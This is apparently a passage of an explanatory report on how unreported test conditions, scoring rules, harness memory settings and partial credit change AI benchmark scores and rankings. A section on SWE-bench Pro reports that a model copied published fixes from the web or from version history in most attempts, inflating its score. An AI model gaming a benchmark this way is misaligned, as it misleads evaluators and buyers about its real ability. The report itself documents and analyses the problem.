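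If uncertainty absorption is the main cause, documents close to the run should report more of the test conditions than documents further away. Moghadasi and Ghaderi seem to offer only weak support for this. They found more detail in the code repositories of OSWorld and MLE-bench than in the papers, but those were the two papers whose full text they failed to load, so they were comparing each repository with an abstract. For a third benchmark, Mind2Web, the paper had more detail than the repository.

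Other explanations probably account for part of the loss. Uncertainty absorption can't explain the loss of a default setting that nobody logged, because nobody had the evidence to withhold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they suspect that the authors' templates didn't include a prompt for the missing details. Developers also have a commercial interest in whether they report 60% or 54%. Baack and colleagues argue that the benchmarks in launch announcements serve mainly as marketing. They note that only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning.

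### How much is missing in public

Researchers can count missing test conditions only in public documents and databases. A developer's private log may include conditions that are missing there, so these counts measure only what outsiders can see. Someone who has to rely on the public score lacks the missing conditions either way.

The largest count comes from Reuel and colleagues, whose database contains about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 entries, one for each combination of model, benchmark and metric. Of these entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the run. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Entries for agent benchmarks also needed two fields about the plan and the limits of the evaluation, and none had either.

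This check is lenient in that an entry can pass without a prompt or a host. It can also be too strict, because an entry fails if it lacks a temperature that would have made no difference to the score. Still, anyone repeating one of these runs would usually have to guess both settings. A well-documented benchmark can still have poorly documented results. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 26 of the 28 descriptive fields the tool checks for, but 98% of its 5,079 results lack a basic setting.

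The median benchmark has three of the 28 fields filled in (10.7%), far fewer than MMLU-Pro. Most of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median therefore mainly reflects how many benchmarks the generator has covered so far.

Developers appear to disclose less than independent evaluators. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs where the database had results from both, developers' results had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and third parties' results had 16.6%. Part of this gap may come from how the results reached the database. Some came from the files that a harness writes, which can include the settings, and others came from published pages. Third parties may have contributed more of the results that came from harness files. The 0.0% is therefore good evidence that developers' settings don't reach the public database, but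 not that developers failed to record them.

Reuel and colleagues also checked how often different parties' scores diverge, by which they mean a difference of more than 5% of the metric's scale (five points for a percentage). They give two answers, 7.2% and 51.9%, which have different denominators:

- The 7.2% refers to pairs of a model and a benchmark. Out of 49,865 pairs, only 1.8%, or about 900, had results from more than one party. Some 65 of these 900 diverged on at least one metric.
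- The 51.9% refers to groups of scores for the same model, benchmark and metric from several organisations. There were 181 such groups, and 94 of them diverged. One pair can contain several groups, because a benchmark can have several metrics.

The 181 groups come from at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 of the 900 pairs apparently had no two scores that could be compared. The 7.2% figure includes those pairs as if they agreed. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often organisations disagree when they report the same thing.

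It is still a rough estimate. The five-point threshold ignores chance. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, two runs of a model that scores about 77% would differ by more than five points between 9% and 24% of the time, even under identical conditions. The software that matches names across sources also makes mistakes. In samples that Reuel and colleagues checked by hand, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, and two different benchmarks under one name would look like a disagreement. One of their examples of divergence is Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, for which one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these scores may not be for the same model.

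Most results can't be checked against a second source, since 98.2% of pairs had only one. Often that source is an independent evaluator, but the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agent scores depend most on the set-up.

Batzner and colleagues found that in their own repository, Every Eval Ever, temperature and the length limit were each filled in 23% of the time and the inference platform (the service that ran the model) 27% of the time. These averages give equal weight to each of the 31 formats in which results arrived, however many results it supplied. The platform was missing or marked "unknown" in 98% of individual results, so the formats that supply most of the results must be among those that omit it. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of entries lacked a temperature, compared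 with 77% in Batzner and colleagues' average, and the choice of average probably also explains much of that difference. Reuel and colleagues' run data come from the same repository, so the two counts are not independent evidence.

Contributors decide what goes into the repository, and neither count comes from a random sample of published results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read papers and code repositories directly instead of using databases. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields: which benchmark was used, the scaffold and environment, the sampling settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and four papers on older, non-agent tests averaged 0.66. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20.

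A single auditor scored all twelve papers in one pass, and several scores were judgement calls. For example, SWE-bench got zero for its scaffold because the paper describes none, although the auditor could have marked the field as not applicable. The scores apply only to the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not to the many later reports that use those benchmarks. A low score doesn't mean the experiment was careless.

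Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap between the two groups to the scaffold field, which the older tests don't have. Their scores don't support this, because the agent average would fall slightly, to 0.36, without that field. Much of the gap comes from cost, which none of the agent papers reported for their test runs, and from vaguer descriptions of the task set and its version. The agent papers scored slightly higher than the others on sampling settings, at 0.56 against 0.50.

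## What happened when the scoring method was not passed on?

In 2023, LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, had scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so there seems to be little room for disagreement about marking.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published the lower score on its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that the score was far below the figure in Meta's paper and raised this in a discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Stanford's harness, HELM, had a third implementation. All three used the same questions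 and showed the model five solved examples before each one, but they used different rules to decide which option the model had chosen.

### One question under three scoring rules

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An evaluator can compare these probabilities directly, or let the model write an answer and mark that. One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the correct option is A. Suppose a model has read the question and the word "Answer:", and gives the options these (invented) probabilities:

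| Option | Letter | Text after the letter | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.020% |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 10% | 0.1% | 0.010% |
| C. via hexokinase | 6% | 1% | 0.060% |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 4% | 0.05% | 0.002% |

The model also assigns a 30% probability to the word "Glucose", which could begin a full sentence, and divides the rest in small amounts among other words.

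- The original code compares only the four letters. A has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.
- HELM takes the most probable token out of the whole vocabulary. That is "Glucose", which isn't the letter A, so the model gets nothing.
- EleutherAI's harness, in its version of January 2023, compares the probabilities of the whole answers, each with its letter and text. C wins, so the model gets nothing.

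Option A loses under the third rule largely because it is long, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The harness could correct for this by averaging the tokens' log probabilities. If A and D are ten tokens long, B eight and C five, the average is −0.85 for A and −1.48 for C, with B and D in between, so A wins. Someone who knew only that the evaluator had compared whole answers still couldn't tell whether the model scored the point.

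Hugging Face does not say which scoring method is best. The original code gives the highest scores, but it helps weak models by ruling out every response except the four letters. It also needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal.

### How the ranking changed

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three implementations:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
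|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

In EleutherAI's harness, Falcon-40B scored highest of the eight, almost 4 points ahead of LLaMA-65B. In the other two implementations it came third, behind both of the larger LLaMA models. Scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, although their rules give different results on the glucose question. The difference is probably small because the five solved examples teach the model to begin its answer with a letter.

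No fixed correction could convert one column of scores into another, because the harness scored LLaMA-65B almost 15 points lower than the original code did, but scored the three weakest models 7 to 10 points higher. The original code had scored those three close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

The scoring rule was probably not the only cause of the gap. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B have similar scores in the original code, but with the harness LLaMA-30B scored 12.7 points lower and Falcon-40B only 3.1 lower. Users in the thread had found a fault in how the older harness split text into tokens, which seemed to affect only models based on LLaMA. One of them estimated that fixing it added around five points on average. The prompts differed too, since the harness left out the line that names the subject. Hugging Face changed all of these at once, so its figures can't show how much each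 contributed.

In a fourth implementation mentioned in the thread, LLaMA-65B scored about 63% and Falcon-40B scored 49%. A commenter called this code incorrect because it let the models write their answers instead of comparing probabilities. HELM also scores what the model writes, so "incorrect" can only mean that the code differs from the original.

Hugging Face gives a hypothetical example of how the mix-up could mislead a developer. Someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it in the harness would get 48.8%, compare it with the published figure, and conclude that the training had failed. The actual events the posts document are a changed ranking and the repair that followed. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness rewrote its MMLU code to match the original, Hugging Face ran all the models again, and the thread closed with a note that the leaderboard now had the correct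 results.

### DROP and the full stop

Later in 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to the leaderboard. DROP gives a model a paragraph and a question that requires counting, sorting or similar reasoning about the paragraph. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including several that did well on the other tests. Hugging Face's post on the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, traces the low scores to two faults in the marking.

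In one example the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", left a blank line, and then invented a new passage about the 2011 census. Before comparing answers, the code converted numbers to a standard form, so the reference answer became "10.0". But the code didn't recognise a number followed by a line break, so it left the model's "10" unchanged. The two answers did not match, and the model scored zero.

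The model would have lost most of the marks even without this fault. DROP's main measure, F1, combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer that the model found. After the clean-up, the model's text had seven distinct words, one of them the answer. In the usual form of the measure, this gives

F1 = 2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25

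or 25 out of 100 for a correct answer.

The outputs contained extra words because the harness let each model write until its first full stop. Good models copied the layout of the solved examples, so they gave the answer and then went on to write another passage. The same rule cut "12.25" off at "12", and no model got a decimal answer right.

Hugging Face tested a fix by cutting the stored answers at the first line break and scoring them again. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, but rescoring could not recover digits that were missing because generation had stopped too early. A proper repair meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the leaderboard's last full update had taken eight years of GPU time. The harness had also followed DROP's official code closely, so the benchmark itself needed a new scoring method. Hugging Face removed DROP from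 the leaderboard.

DROP is therefore partly a case of flawed measurement. The scoring code was public, but a reader who saw only a model's DROP score could not tell that it partly measured how soon the model stopped writing.

### Mathematics answers that the software could not read

The leaderboard had a similar fault when scoring GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it treated a colon as the end of the answer. The discussion thread *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard* reports scores between 2 and 12 for the WizardMath models, whereas their developers had published scores of 64 and 81 for two of them. Some of the stored answers were incomplete.

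In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives the GSM8K fault as one reason, along with tests that had become too easy and signs that some models had trained on the questions. The leaderboard had also stayed on one version of the harness to keep its scores comparable, but EleutherAI kept changing the harness, and people who ran a newer version themselves got different results.

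The new leaderboard also rescaled each test score before averaging, so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result 100. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. The plain averages are 26 for A and 25 for B, so A is ahead. Guessing earns 50 on the second test, so after rescaling A scores 4 on it and B, which did worse than chance, scores 0. The averages become 2 for A and 5 for B, so B is ahead.

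One of the new tests consisted of 1,324 hard mathematics problems. In July 2024, a user called invalid-access, in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM*, pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, had a score of only 2.72 on it. Another user wondered whether the software was misreading the answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) later described such misreadings at each step of the marking:

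- The software looked for the answer in a set sentence that began "Final answer is". If a model wrote "So it's 1/9", or put its answer in a box as mathematicians often do, the software found no answer.
- It then converted the answer to algebra, but it couldn't convert "100%", most intervals or a matrix.
- When it compared the result with the reference answer, 0.333333 did not count as 1/3, and "k = 1" did not count as 1.

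Hugging Face replaced this software with its own checker, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, each model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in boxes. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top. In the overall ranking, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

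The old scores were still valid for some purposes. Hugging Face says the strict format was a problem for someone who wants to know how good a model is at mathematics. A company that feeds a model's answers into another program might care just as much whether the model follows a format, but it would need to know that the score measured both mathematical ability and formatting.

Other researchers still found errors in Math-Verify after Hugging Face wrote that it had completely fixed the problems the company listed. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that the checker can misjudge unusual formats and problems with several answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers, including Hugging Face's, and found that they had marked some correct answers wrong. The Qwen-Math checker, for example, accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 5%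 to 14% of correct ones, depending on the problem set.

On March 14, 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among the evaluation team's archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023. More than two million people had visited it in the ten months before the 2024 overhaul, and some of them probably chose a model by its rank. Hugging Face's posts document changes in scores and rankings, but no case of anyone choosing a different model because of them.

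### Wrong failures in agent tests

Software that marks agents also rejects correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and concluded that 15.3% were not the agent's fault. In 10.7% of the attempts the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One task in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. Two language models judged every attempt in the review, and two groups of people checked 104, including all those on which the models disagreed.

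On OSWorld alone, the checker had wrongly rejected 8 of the 57 attempts it marked as failures, or 14%. If that rate held for every agent, an agent that scored 40% should have scored about 48%, and one that scored 80% should have scored about 83%. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 34. The true correction could be smaller, because Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and could not count attempts that the checker had wrongly passed. The rate also varies by benchmark. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 on WorkArena, which checks specific fields in a business database.

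### The same loss, two perplexities

Even when the software judges every output correctly, the score depends on how those judgements are combined into one number. Batzner and colleagues trace Llama-2-7B's two perplexities, 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, to two kinds of software for testing compressed models. The scripts that came with the compression methods GPTQ and SpinQuant divide the loss by the number of tokens, while EleutherAI's harness divides it by the number of words or bytes.

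If compression raises a model's perplexity per token from 5.47 to 5.60, an increase of 2.4%, the harness would report about 9.07 per word. Comparing that with the 5.47 in an earlier paper would make the increase look like 66%. The opposite mistake would make a badly compressed version, with a perplexity of 8.0 per token, look better than the original model at 8.79 per word.

A reader can't convert between the two with a fixed factor, because models split text into tokens differently. The two figures for Llama-2-7B imply about 1.28 tokens per word:

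ln 8.79 / ln 5.47 ≈ 1.28

For OPT-6.7B, an older model, Batzner and colleagues give a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. The choice of unit therefore also affects comparisons between models, since OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. These figures show how a wrong conclusion could arise, but they do not come from a study that drew one.

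### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, has 108 much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in its tests, completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for the company's new model. Most of the difference between these figures comes from the scoring rule.

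Each task has a list of checkpoints, 27 on average. Under all-or-nothing scoring, which XLANG Lab calls binary, a task counts only if the agent earns full credit. Under partial scoring, the agent keeps whatever share of the credit it earned. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that reports both, writes them as

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

where s is the agent's share of the credit on a task and N the number of tasks.

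On ten tasks with 20 equal checkpoints each, an agent that passed 19 checkpoints on every task would score 95% under partial scoring and 0% under binary scoring, for identical outputs. A second agent that completed four tasks perfectly and passed no checkpoints on the other six would score 40% under both rules. The first agent would suit someone who checks and completes the work by hand, but only the second would produce an expense claim that is ready to submit.

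XLANG Lab added partial credit because binary scoring gives zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed a final check. It still treats binary completion as its main measure. On the same runs, Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% with binary scoring and 54.8% with partial credit, so the tasks it did not complete earned about 43% of full credit on average. The scoring method also affects how far apart the models seem. Opus 4.8 completed two and a half times as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its partial-credit score was only about 1.3 times as high.

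When both models could take several actions per step, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 18.2% to 13.0% under binary scoring but lost by 48.9% to 49.5% under partial scoring. With 108 tasks, the first gap is only about one standard error and the second is just 0.6 points, so these runs don't establish which model is better under either scoring rule.

OpenAI's 72.6% is a partial score, and the results table in its announcement labels it "v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score". The main text gives the figure without mentioning partial credit, and a footnote there explains the offline set but not the scoring rule. A reader who compared the figure in the main text with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would see a lead of 52 points. Against Opus 4.8's partial score, the lead is about 18 points. Even the partial scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a later release and only the 82 tasks that work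 without internet access.

The same footnote does mention another difference in scoring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, so OpenAI compared Astra with Claude scores that the benchmark's developers obtained under the official settings. Under those settings, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points below Astra.

Nobody can calculate Astra's binary score from its partial-credit score of 72.6% alone. If its unfinished tasks earned 43% of the credit on average, as Opus 4.8's did, it completed about 52% of the tasks. If they earned 60%, it completed about 32%.

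## What happened when the tools and memory given to the model were not passed on?

The announcement in which OpenAI reported Astra's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 also listed a score of 99.9% for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The same row of the table listed 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, while Sol lost it after every move. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, also ran Astra under conditions like Sol's, and the model scored 62.7%.

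### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a model sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and picks an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The grid changes, and the model picks again. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by experiment. Later levels combine what a player should have learned in earlier ones. Anyone can play the 25 public games, but official scores come from a "semi-private" set of 55, which ARC Prize does not publish.

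The scoring rule rewards players who need few actions. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many earns 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more.

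A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people would score about 7.8%, so the final percentage is not the share of games solved. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, nevertheless read Sol's 7.8% as meaning that it solved fewer than one game in ten. The rule also lowers the score of a model that forgets, because rediscovering how a key works takes extra actions.

### What each harness lets a model remember

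ARC Prize uses "harness" for both the software that runs the test and what that software lets the model remember, though the latter is strictly part of the scaffold. Its Standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The model's visible replies stay in the record for later turns, so it can leave notes for itself. The harness discards the hidden text that a reasoning model produces before it replies, and drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters.

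Under that limit, the record holds at most about 42 grids, because a grid has 4,096 cells and each takes at least one character. One level in ARC Prize's examples takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a model's developer built for long conversations. With OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, a feature called compaction shortens the older material so the model can still use it.

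### Two settings and a tripled score

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at Sol's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's researchers, too, at first thought Sol was not very bright, but then traced much of its confusion to the discarded reasoning and the missing history.

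They ran Sol again with both settings changed, and it scored almost three times as high while producing a sixth of the output. But they did this on the public games, whereas Sol's official 7.8% comes from the semi-private set:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
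| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The tripling is therefore from 13.3% to 38.3%, not from 7.8%. If the two settings had raised Sol's score on the semi-private games by the same factor, it would have scored about 22% there. This is only a rough guess, since the games differ. ARC Prize's April paper calls the public games easier than the semi-private ones, while the testing policy in *ARC Prize Verified* calls them harder.

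The missing figure matters for comparisons with Anthropic's Opus 5, because at about 22%, Sol would still have been behind. Opus 5 had set the record of 30.2% five days before OpenAI's post, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* described that as nearly four times Sol's score. After the post, the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reversed the order, based on Sol's 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%. Those two scores came from different harnesses and different task sets.

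### 99.9% against 7.8%

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model's results on the semi-private set under both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
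| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so the small differences among the scores with the adapter may be noise. The 36-point gap at maximum effort is far too large to be noise.

In the last row, the score rose by more than 60 points with reasoning set to "none". If "none" really switches off hidden reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain would have come from the way it handles a long conversation. This remains a guess, because neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports a score with only one of the two settings changed.

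OpenAI's launch table listed the 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that Astra ran with two changed settings, which were meant to match real use better and did not specifically target the benchmark. Readers could learn from the footnote that the set-up was unusual, but the announcement left out the 62.7%. It also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on Astra beating the human baseline for actions on 96% of levels. ARC Prize makes clear in its report that the 96% figure also comes from an adapter run.

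The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% then spread through the press. The technology site The Next Web (TNW) had printed it without mentioning the harness, and a follow-up article about artificial general intelligence (AGI) described human parity on the same basis. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected both articles and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

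On that comparison, Astra gained 55 points over Sol, whereas the mixed pair shows a gain of 92. Comparing both models with the adapter would also be fair, but Sol has no score with it. If Sol's score were 22%, as guessed, the gain would be about 78 points. Astra was a very large advance under any of these comparisons, but the mixed pair overstates it.

Some writers reported both harnesses at launch. Buntz (2026) put the lower score first in his headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the programmer Simon Willison gave both scores with their costs. They could do so because ARC Prize had published its table that day, so reports that left out the harness lost it in the retelling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column, so anyone who copies these scores should look up the harness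 first.

The documented consequences are that a published conclusion changed and that ARC Prize changed how it reports results. In June, the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* didn't mention any harness (the tools and memory given to the model). By September 9, ARC Prize had added descriptions of both harnesses. In its report on Astra, it also promised to label the harness behind each result.

### One set-up for everyone, or each model's own?

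ARC Prize wants to test every model with the same plain set-up, so that any difference in score comes from the model. It also worries that people will build their own understanding of the games into the harness, the software around the model. Before the release, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried these on the full public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. A high score with such a harness partly reflects its designer's understanding of the games.

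OpenAI objects that the plain set-up tests its models in a way they aren't meant to be used. The company trains them to keep their reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. OpenAI gains from higher scores, and its post advises developers to use its newer programming interface. But its two settings contain no knowledge of the games, so ARC Prize's evidence about purpose-built harnesses doesn't apply to them.

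François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

Which score is more useful depends on the reader's question. Someone asking how much OpenAI's models improved between July and September needs two scores from the same harness, and only the Standard harness supplies both. The case for using it is weaker when comparing models from different companies. According to The Decoder, one disputed point was whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, Opus 5 had an advantage over Sol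 even though both were tested with the same software.

The 99.9% score is more informative for a company that plans to build on OpenAI's current interface, because its product can use the same memory features. If its software drops the model's reasoning between requests, as the Standard harness does, the company should expect a result closer to the lower score. Neither score predicts how well the model would handle the company's own work, which probably doesn't resemble puzzle games.

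The adapter is arguably the fairer test for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's policy is to give humans and models the same procedure as far as possible, and a person doesn't forget every thought after each move. However, ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, while a model under the Standard harness can write itself notes. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage with those notes alone. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but it is stricter than the conditions the human testers faced. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI under either harness.

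A risk assessor would want to know the most a model can do, and even the adapter may not show that. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, and the model wrote its own maze solver and planning tools. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, although its official score was 30.2%. An assessor who took 30.2% as Opus 5's limit would have been badly wrong, even if part of Nvidia's result reflects clever engineering.

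OpenAI was therefore right that 7.8% was a poor measure of how Sol performs as its customers use it. But the same argument applies to OpenAI's own launch table, which compared Astra in normal use with Sol in the set-up that OpenAI had criticised five weeks earlier.

### Fourteen per cent of what?

In July 2026, Geeky Gadgets, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had "a 14% decline" on coding tests under stricter conditions such as limited internet access. It credited Better Stack, a software company, but didn't name the benchmark or the original study. AInauten, a German AI news site, shortened this further in the headline of *AI Benchmarks*, to a 14% fall in performance without internet access.

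The 14% figure matches the fall from 87.1% to 73.0% that Cursor measured on SWE-bench Pro, but that fall is 14.1 percentage points, or 16% of the original score. The wrong unit makes little difference here, because a 14% decline would have left the model at 74.9%. It would matter much more for a model that started at 20%, which would fall to 6% if it lost 14 percentage points but only to about 17% if it lost 14% of its score.

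The missing name of the benchmark is a bigger problem. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor's account of the study, Jain reports that the same model lost only 9.1 points on a second test, SWE-bench Multilingual. The headline is also wrong about the cause. Cursor blocked most of the internet but still allowed access to approved sites for installing software packages. It also removed the project's version history, where a model can find the later change that fixed the fault.

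Jain had a second AI system read all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. It classified 57% as having found the published fix on the web and 9% as having searched the version history. Of the successful attempts, 63%, or about 400, had retrieved the fix. With the restrictions in place, the model solved only about 100 fewer tasks, so it could apparently have solved most of the other 300 without looking up the fix. Some of the 100 may not have involved copying, because the restrictions also prevented the model from reading ordinary documentation.

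The effect differs enough between models to change their order. These are four of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The order of the last three models changes completely. The apparent progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 shrinks from 15 points to 6, so a reader who didn't know about the access would overestimate it by a factor of about 2.5. Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code, including its own, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, more than any other model in the study.

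*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a slightly larger drop still for GLM-5.2, which scored 21.48 points lower with protections against such shortcuts than in a normal run. The size of the gap also depends on details that are easy to leave out. Jain found that models looked for published answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later history from the software images they supply, so evaluators using images of different ages can unintentionally give a model different access to that history.

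Internet access is sometimes worth allowing in a test, because programmers look things up and a company may want to know how well a model does that. But a new fault in the company's own code won't have a published fix for the model to find, so the score without internet access is probably the better guide to such work. The news site devtake gives Opus 4.8's launch score on SWE-bench Pro as 69.2%. With Cursor's 87.1% and 73.0%, the model has three scores on the same benchmark, and a buyer would need to know the access rules and scaffold behind each to choose among them.

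### The coding tables of September 2026

Four developers released models in the first week of September 2026 (Marie, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, 2026). On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks (not the model DeepSWE-preview mentioned earlier), Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called Muse Spark 1.3 "very competitive" with the leading models (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

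Marie points out that these scores come from more than one experiment. Google's notes state that its rivals' DeepSWE scores come from a public leaderboard, and Meta's notes give the same source. Reusing a published score is fine if the conditions match, but a developer can run its new model with the latest scaffold and the highest effort, then compare the result with older or lower-effort scores for its rivals' models.

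The developers disclosed different amounts about their own runs:

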